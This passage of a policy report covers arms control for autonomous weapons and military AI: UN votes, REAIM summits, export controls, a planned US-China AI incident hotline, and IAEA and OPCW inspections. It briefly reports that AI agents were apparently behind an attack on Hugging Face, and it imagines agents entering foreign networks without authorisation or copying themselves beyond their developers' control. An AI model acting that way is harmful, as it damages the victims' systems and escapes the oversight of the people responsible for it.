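The advantage of this hybrid was that most major exporters had helped write the text before the vote, and states that abstained could still join later. China abstained in 2013 and joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia has never signed. Some governments still object to the procedure. Cuba's delegate complained in 2023 that states had adopted the treaty prematurely and without consensus, according to the United Nations, while India's said that its export controls already met the treaty's objective. It is hard to show that the treaty has reduced arms sales. France and the United Kingdom, both members, kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

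The nuclear ban went further but achieved less with the nuclear-armed states. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates by consensus, had produced no treaty since 1996. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold negotiations under its own rules, which do not require consensus. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The participating states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

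None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and estimates of China's arsenal have roughly doubled since 2017. Opposition to the treaty has not softened. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution supporting it by 119 votes to 45, the United Nations reported. Japan has sponsored an Assembly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons every year for 33 years, yet it did not send observers to the treaty's review conference in New York in late 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

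| Treaty | Forum that failed | From launch to adoption | Support at the time | Members in 2026 | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | CCW | October 1996 to September 1997 | 122 states signed in December 1997 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW | February 2007 to May 2008 | 107 states adopted it | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine |
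| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conferences deciding by consensus | July 2012 to April 2013 | 154 for, 3 against, 23 abstaining | More than 110 | United States, Russia, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Conference on Disarmament | March to July 2017 | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The two Assembly votes are a weak guide to which states will eventually be bound. More than 40 states that voted for the nuclear ban have still not joined it, while the Mine Ban Treaty gained members well beyond its original 122 signatories. Its supporters were asking most governments to give up a cheap weapon of modest military value, and were offering money and help to clear mines from their land.

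### What the Assembly has asked for on autonomous weapons

Austria has led the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 November: 164–5–8 | 22 December: 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 5 November: 161–3–13 | 2 December: 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
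| 2025 | 6 November: 156–5–8 | 1 December: 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | October: 163–5, abstentions not reported | December: no count available | Negotiations on rules |

Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists the five opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. This is the latest firm count, because Jiji Press's report on the Assembly's nuclear disarmament vote on 3 December gave no figure for autonomous weapons.

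Small changes in the vote totals mean very little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that the number in favour rose by five between the committee and the full Assembly in 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes only in the Assembly.

Changes among the states with large weapons programmes matter more, and they are not encouraging for treaty supporters. The United States supported the 2023 resolution, while warning against any "parallel process" that would weaken the CCW's expert group, but by December 2025 it was voting against. China and Türkiye abstained in the 2023 committee vote and again in the Assembly two years later. India is a partial exception. It voted against in 2023 but neither voted against nor abstained in December 2025. Poland, which was then withdrawing from the Mine Ban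 Treaty, abstained.

Many of the governments and campaign groups that submitted views for the Secretary-General's report complained that the CCW group had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In response, the 2024 resolution created what Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called a new forum under UN auspices. The forum let states outside the CCW join the discussion for the first time, and it covered ethics and security as well as the law of war.

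The consultations, held in New York in May 2025, had no mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 96 states attended, fewer than the 120 or more that later went to the Review Conference in Geneva. The campaign wanted another round, but the resolution that Austria and 30 co-sponsors tabled that autumn only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges" and asked the CCW parties to finish their work.

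Stop Killer Robots described this as a modest approach, meant to show support for the expert group without prejudging its outcome. The sponsors also dropped criminal law from the list of bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. It was in the 2024 text, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, but is not in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). If the sponsors chose milder text to keep the major powers' support, they failed, since votes against rose from three to six.

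A credible threat to leave a consensus forum can make its members work harder to agree. The resolutions may have had more influence on the CCW than on the states that opposed them. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the first committee vote, the CCW parties agreed on the expert group's mandate to draft elements of an instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The timing does not prove a connection, but something similar happened with cluster munitions. In November 2007, nine months after Norway launched its rival process, the CCW parties agreed to the negotiations they had failed to agree on a year earlier.

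### Who wants to move the talks

Campaigners are the most willing to leave a consensus forum. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that states which still valued international law should go ahead without the others if necessary. Officials are more cautious. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian ambassador, called 2026 a "decisive year" in a speech to Asian and Pacific governments that April (Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*), but Austria spent the year pressing for a mandate inside the CCW.

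Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, said after the Review Conference that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that whether they launch an equivalent of the Oslo process depends on what the CCW group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on their own political will (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

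States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have enough support to begin a separate process. Around 100 countries favoured such rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Axworthy started with about 50 countries and Norway with 46. The process would still need a government willing to do what they did, by naming a date, paying for meetings and accepting a quarrel with Washington.

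### The case for leaving and the case for staying

The best argument for leaving is speed. If a group of states issued an invitation early in 2027 and kept to the pace of the mine and cluster munition talks, it would have a text by about the middle of 2028, when the CCW group would still be deciding what kind of document to recommend. Defenders of the CCW can fairly answer that agreeing on a text quickly does not mean it will quickly change what states do. Diplomats negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in a few months in 2017, but no state has dismantled a warhead because of it.

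Leaving a consensus forum should also produce a clearer text. Supporters could restore the safeguards that the expert group dropped in September and consider a ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots calls such a ban essential and says the group never properly addressed it. But supporters would first have to agree among themselves. France would probably still want some non-binding provisions, and the exemption for target-seeking submunitions shows that allies of the United States can win concessions even without a veto.

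A treaty's power to stigmatise autonomous weapons even among non-members is more doubtful. Mines suited this strategy because they stay where soldiers laid them, injure farmers and children for decades, and are easy to identify when dug up. An autonomous drone usually destroys itself on impact, and its wreckage may not reveal whether a person chose the target. Critics can shame a government for using a weapon only if they can show that it did. The treaty might help by requiring members to keep mission records and investigate suspicious strikes, but Russia or Israel, as non-members, would have no duty to open their records.

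Those who want to stay say that the main producers would be absent from any treaty made elsewhere. Russia's delegate added in the First Committee in 2023 that moving the subject would fragment the discussion, according to the United Nations. Supporters of leaving often answer that the United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it worked. But the treaty worked largely because heavily mined countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique joined it, along with former exporters such as Italy. With autonomous weapons, much of the reported use and development is by states that would probably stay out. Mother Jones (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. Whatever its diplomats say, Ukraine is unlikely to give that up while Russia keeps it.

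A treaty without the great powers could still help limit the spread of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones, that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors can easily buy or even build them. Many of the companies that could supply components and software are in middle-sized countries that support a treaty. Export rules among those countries would make these weapons harder for armed groups to get, though they would not stop a competent programmer with a commercial drone.

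States that stay in the CCW for the sake of verification would not get inspections, because the elements that the expert group agreed in September do not provide for them. Verification matters more for autonomous weapons than for mines. A member of the Mine Ban Treaty can destroy its stockpile in front of observers, but autonomy sits in software, which an army can copy, hide or restore with an update. A state that gives it up therefore takes a larger risk, and would reasonably want its rivals under the same inspections, which only their own governments can permit. A treaty negotiated only among willing states can also leave verification unsettled. The nuclear ban provides for a "competent international authority" to verify disarmament but left the choice of that authority for later, which was easy to do because no nuclear-armed state was there to object.

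On balance, the arguments for staying in the CCW are not decisive, because it is not on course to bind the main producers. States also give up less by going elsewhere than the word "leaving" implies, because they can negotiate in two places at once. Supporters of the cluster munition treaty kept their seats in the CCW. In 2011 about 50 states used the consensus rule there to block a weaker protocol, backed by the United States, that would have permitted many of the weapons they had just banned.

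A separate treaty would most likely set a firm rule for perhaps a hundred states and put some pressure on the rest, less than the mine ban did but probably more than the nuclear ban. Its supporters do not have to choose between a separate treaty and the CCW before the CCW group reports. They could ask the Assembly in autumn 2027 to schedule a negotiating conference for early 2029, under its own voting rules, and cancel it if the CCW agrees on a binding protocol first.

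## Do summits, clubs and bilateral talks do better on military AI?

Armed forces use AI mostly to sort intelligence, rank possible targets and recommend plans to commanders, not to fire weapons. For example, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the Maven Smart System helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover such a system, because a person still decides whether to attack. That person may have little time to question the targets, because the software produces them faster than any staff officer could check them.

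No treaty body is responsible for military AI as a whole. The General Assembly, where nearly every state is represented, debates it. Smaller groups of governments have written their own texts, and the United States and China have begun to discuss it directly.

### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain in autumn 2024. The Assembly adopted it that December by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General in 2025, the first on the subject, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

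A second resolution followed on 1 December 2025. Votes in favour rose to 167, but the United States, which had supported the first text, now voted against, as did Israel and Burundi. The Arms Control Association reports that the American delegation said the new text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution created very little beyond the three-day exchange in Geneva, so the Americans were objecting to where such talks might lead. China was not among the five opponents or the five states that abstained, which the United Nations lists as Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia.

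The United States stayed away from the Geneva meeting on 15–17 June 2026. Many participants worried that AI speeds up decisions in combat, leaving less time for human judgement and making unintended escalation more likely. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding. Klare reports that participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months preparing options for the Assembly's autumn session.

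It is unclear how far that session took up the suggestion. Press reports from October 2026 give a committee vote count on autonomous weapons but none on a new text about military AI or nuclear command.

Even fewer of the states concerned supported the 2025 resolution on nuclear command. Mexico and other sponsors feared that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not, but may have been among the 44 states that abstained.

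### The REAIM summits

REAIM meetings bring together ministers, officers, companies and researchers for two days. A government that endorses the outcome does not have to report on what it does afterwards.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a short "call to action" on the responsible use of military AI. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States and China, but India and Israel did not. The organisers had not invited Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier.

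About 60 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. It says that people remain responsible for what AI systems do, that armies should test the systems and train the people who use them, and that humans should stay in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

Support then fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of 20 principles. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the list, among others, but the United States and China declined. The principles call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and, where national security allows, sharing information about how each state oversees military AI.

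Delegates in A Coruña gave reporters two explanations for the drop. Some governments hesitated to sign anything while relations between Washington and its European allies were so tense, and others were uncomfortable with a text that was more concrete than the earlier ones. It's hard to say which mattered more, since the relations and the text changed at the same time. If the second explanation is right, the summits have the same problem as the CCW, which is that states will praise responsible use in general but are reluctant to say what it requires of their own forces. Ukraine is a modest counterexample, since it endorsed the more specific text while fighting a war in which it relies on AI.

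### The American declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States also published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised in November 2023. The declaration is the most practical of the texts. Its ten measures include legal reviews, approval by senior officials for the uses with the gravest consequences, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

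By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Most were allies or partners of the United States, and China, Russia and India had not joined. The endorsing states did more to follow up than REAIM's did, meeting at the University of Maryland in March 2024 and forming working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight.

But the declaration has no secretariat, budget or duty to report, so it depends heavily on the government that convened it. Its standing is now doubtful, because the Trump administration has since opposed the Assembly's resolution, missed the Geneva exchange and declined the A Coruña principles. None of this formally cancels the American endorsement, and the Pentagon may still follow many of the measures because commanders have their own reasons to want tested systems. But the declaration gives other members no right to ask for evidence that it does.

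### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement instead restricts who can buy military technology. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. Each member requires its exporters to get a licence for anything on the lists and decides for itself whether to grant one. Members also tell each other about some of the sales they approve or refuse. The lists have no treaty behind them, but national laws usually copy them, which gives them legal force.

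Wassenaar is a small club, but it can still deadlock because it decides by consensus and its members include Russia, which has reportedly blocked many updates to the control lists since 2022. China is not a member. The lists work best for objects that a customs officer can identify, such as a machine tool or a chip above a certain performance level. AI models are harder to control this way because a developer can send the file abroad in minutes, and an army and a bank may use the same model.

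The United States has therefore acted outside the arrangement. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on its own in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later limited exports of the machines that make them. Such controls can change quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The controls also have limits. In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200, the best chip it can buy from the American company Nvidia under licence, because it is trying to build its own.

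Export controls may slow a rival's army, but they don't limit what the exporting states' own armies do with AI. They also cause resentment well beyond China. In November, the Second Committee passed a Russian resolution on civil AI. It opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. CNews reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. These are not especially influential states, but the resolution won a majority.

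### Speed, reach and influence on the UN

The smaller groups were faster. The first REAIM text and the American declaration appeared in 2023, more than a year before the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. They took months to draft, while the CCW's experts needed three years. The declaration also sets out what armies should do, whereas the Assembly's resolutions on military AI mainly organise further discussion.

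| Text | Date | States in support | Notable states that did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action | February 2023 | About 60 | Russia (not invited), India, Israel |
| US-led Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM blueprint | September 2024 | About 60 | China, Russia, India |
| First Assembly resolution on military AI | December 2024 | 159 | Russia, North Korea |
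| Second Assembly resolution on military AI | December 2025 | 167 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea |
| REAIM principles | February 2026 | 35 | United States, China, Russia |

The totals suggest that faster processes win the support of far fewer countries, though the comparison is a little misleading, since voting for a three-day meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a list of practices for its army. Support from the United States and China has depended more on changes in their own policies than on whether a text came from a summit or the UN. The United States supported every text on military AI until the end of 2024 and none of those in the table after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. China endorsed the first REAIM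 text but neither of the next two.

Some of the summits' work has clearly reached the UN. The two governments that hosted the first REAIM meetings wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. Under the second, as UNODA quotes it, states are to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals" in Geneva, which lets them bring in texts agreed elsewhere.

The record on human control of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In July 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States included the same promise in the first version of its declaration in February 2023 but removed it from the November version. The promise returned in the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. Two months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed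 that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. When the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command in 2025, the three governments that made the 2022 promise voted against the resolution.

They may have had a reason other than disliking the forum. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's text covers entire command, control and communications systems, including networks that carry data and warnings automatically. A government could sincerely promise that a president will decide on a launch and still refuse to let other states dictate how it runs its warning computers. But the three could have explained this and abstained. By voting no, they left the impression that they will accept the rule only as a promise they make themselves.

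### Washington and Beijing

The Biden–Xi statement was short and included no mechanism for carrying it out. American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they didn't set up regular meetings.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI safety, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. Including AI in the trade talks has a practical advantage, because those talks are held often and both presidents care about them. But the officials in charge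 normally negotiate tariffs, and a trade quarrel could interrupt the work on AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week. They separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference could matter if an incident involved a fairly simple system that one side did not consider super intelligence.

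Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

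That would be a broader promise than the one from 2024, but there is little evidence for it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. In China's account, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) doesn't mention armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a military rule.

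Bessent's wording also leaves open how much human involvement is required. Centrum.cz asks whether it would be enough for a general to approve an operation in which software then selects hundreds of targets, or whether a commander must confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's army wants AI because the technology could help it act faster than its opponents.

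A wider summit in Shenzhen the same day added little. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Reports so far describe the preparations but no result. Ahead of the talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

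### What an incident channel needs

A hotline for AI incidents is less ambitious than a treaty, and it suits two governments better than all 193 UN members. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. They chose a teleprinter link because written messages are harder to misunderstand than interpreted speech. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the USS *Liberty*, a damaged American ship, and were not joining the war.

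An AI hotline would have a similar purpose. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

A government has to know what happened before it can give that assurance. Johnson knew where his aircraft were, but with frontier models the first people to know are usually employees of a private company, and sometimes they don't know either. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the White House could have spent a week truthfully denying any knowledge of an American attack.

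A channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules. California requires frontier model developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long in a crisis, and the reports go to the state rather than to the federal government, which would run the hotline. A useful federal rule would require companies to report within hours any sign that their systems had entered a foreign network, even before they were sure of the cause. China can order its companies to do the same, but the United States would have no way to check that they had complied.

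The two sides also need a threshold for sending an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times report, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The Americans and Soviets faced a simpler question, because both knew what a nuclear detonation was. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to one. For AI, a list of events would probably work better than a general phrase such as "serious incident". It might include an agent operating without authorisation in the other country's networks, the theft of a model that is good at hacking, and a developer's loss of control over a system that can copy itself. The list would have to be short enough that officials keep reading the alerts, but long enough to cover the strange early cases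 in which a warning helps most.

An AI hotline needs someone competent on duty at both ends. In mid-November 2026, public statements did not say who that would be or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Operators of the US-Soviet hotline, set up in 1963, sent test messages every hour. In 1987 Washington and Moscow added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night and handle routine notices such as advance warning of missile tests. Routine traffic keeps a channel working and gives each side some idea of what a normal message looks like. Regular exchanges about minor incidents could do the same for an AI channel. Its staff would need to understand machine learning and network security and have the authority to wake a defence minister.

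Confidentiality is harder than it was for nuclear accidents, because a truthful alert could reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do and where a company's security failed. CBS News reports that Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". Companies will be just as reluctant if their reports could end up in Beijing. The governments could limit an alert to the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps to contain it, and agree that sending one is not an admission of legal responsibility.

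The recipient still has to believe the message. During the cold war, each side had radars and satellites that could help it check a claim about a missile. In an AI incident, the victim's engineers could check part of the story against their own computer logs if the alert included network addresses and samples of the agent's code. But they could not confirm that the incident was an accident, because a government could release an agent on purpose and then use the hotline to apologise.

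The two countries' experience with ordinary hotlines suggests that China might not answer an AI hotline in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes shown displeasure by not answering, and a new line for AI will not change that by itself. A duty to acknowledge every alert within an hour or so, even without a substantive reply, would at least separate the technical exchange from the political one. The planned memorandum between the armed forces could include the same duty, which would matter if an AI agent got into a military network and the trade officials who run the AI dialogue were the wrong people to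 call.

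## What have existing inspection bodies achieved, and what made it possible?

No government has agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its military AI. But governments have admitted inspectors to reactors, chemical plants and missile bases, and people who propose an inspectorate for AI usually start from one of those examples. The IAEA checks nuclear material and the OPCW checks chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the planet for nuclear explosions. American and Russian officers counted each other's nuclear missiles for decades without an international body. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors.

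| System | What states declare | What inspectors check | Who may enter | Who judges the evidence | What can follow a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Quantities of uranium and plutonium, seals, camera records, dust samples | IAEA inspectors | Board of 35 governments | Report to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons, listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Destruction of weapons; equipment, records and samples at plants | OPCW inspectors | Executive Council of 41 governments, then all members | Loss of rights in the organisation; report to the UN |
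| CTBTO | Large chemical explosions, voluntarily | Seismic waves, sound in air and water, radioactive particles and gases | Nobody until the treaty is in force | Each government for itself | Nothing until the treaty is in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, in yearly reports | Nothing | Nobody | Each government, or the Security Council after a complaint | Security Council investigation |
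| New START (2011–2026) | Numbers and locations of long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads | Warheads on selected missiles, serial numbers | Officers of the other country | Each government, with a joint commission for disputes | Suspension or withdrawal |

### Nuclear material

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it is. Plant operators record every delivery and transfer. Inspectors audit these records by weighing containers, analysing samples and checking the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. If the measurements fall short of the records by more than the expected error, somebody may have removed material.

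This works because a bomb needs a fairly large and well-known amount of material. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 as one "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for a first weapon. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) restated its aim of detecting the loss of that much within one month. The agency reports that its staff made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

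Auditing cannot find what a state leaves out of its accounts. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, declared its reactors and passed regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre where inspectors had for years visited only the declared buildings.

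The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, and laboratories can find single particles of enriched uranium in it.

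The IAEA (2025) reports that by the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which means it had found no sign of a hidden programme. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the declared material. Another 15 states, most with very little nuclear material, still had an older and lighter agreement, under which the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion.

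IAEA safeguards don't cover nuclear arsenals. The five nuclear powers in the NPT voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civil plants. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspections of particular facilities. Inspectors therefore check whether other countries have kept a promise not to build bombs, but the strongest military powers have never had to accept the same checks.

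North Korea is the IAEA's worst failure, although the inspectors did their job well. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT a month later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 but had to leave again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to go back "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

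The same methods work far better when a government wants to prove its good faith. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and admitted this in 1993. Inspectors then visited the former weapons sites, interviewed staff and compared years of production records with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete.

### Iran

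The IAEA had precise figures on Iran's enriched uranium until it lost access. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure.

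On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November.

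By then, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). They stopped all fieldwork in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026), and a second war began at the end of that month. In September they visited the Bushehr power plant, but by mid-November they had seen no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency aims to notice within one month if a bomb's worth of the uranium is missing, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November that it had not been able to follow the uranium continuously for about 18 months (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

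The agency can neither rule out nor prove that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Iran's ambassador to the agency said the military strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors cannot work under bombardment, but that does not explain why Iran has refused to report how much uranium it has left and where it is. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister added political conditions, saying inspectors could return to those sites only after the war ended permanently and Iran's demands were met.

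Israel began bombing Iran a day after the Board's finding. It had planned the attack long before, and the finding did not cause it, but any government thinking of opening sensitive sites to inspectors will notice the timing. The presence of inspectors in Iran's enrichment plants also did not protect the plants from attack.

### Chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty that has led to the verified destruction of a whole declared class of weapons of mass destruction. It sets the same rules for all 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Each must declare any chemical weapons it holds and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

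Destroying old shells was expensive but easy to observe. Checking that nobody makes new ones is harder, because a factory that makes pesticides can also make nerve agents or their ingredients. The convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is on the strictest list. Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can be made into mustard gas, is on the next strictest. Companies report through their governments how much of these chemicals they produce, and OPCW teams visit roughly 240 plants in a normal year to check the equipment and records against those reports. A company can cover machinery or withhold a formula to protect its trade secrets, if it satisfies the inspectors in some other way.

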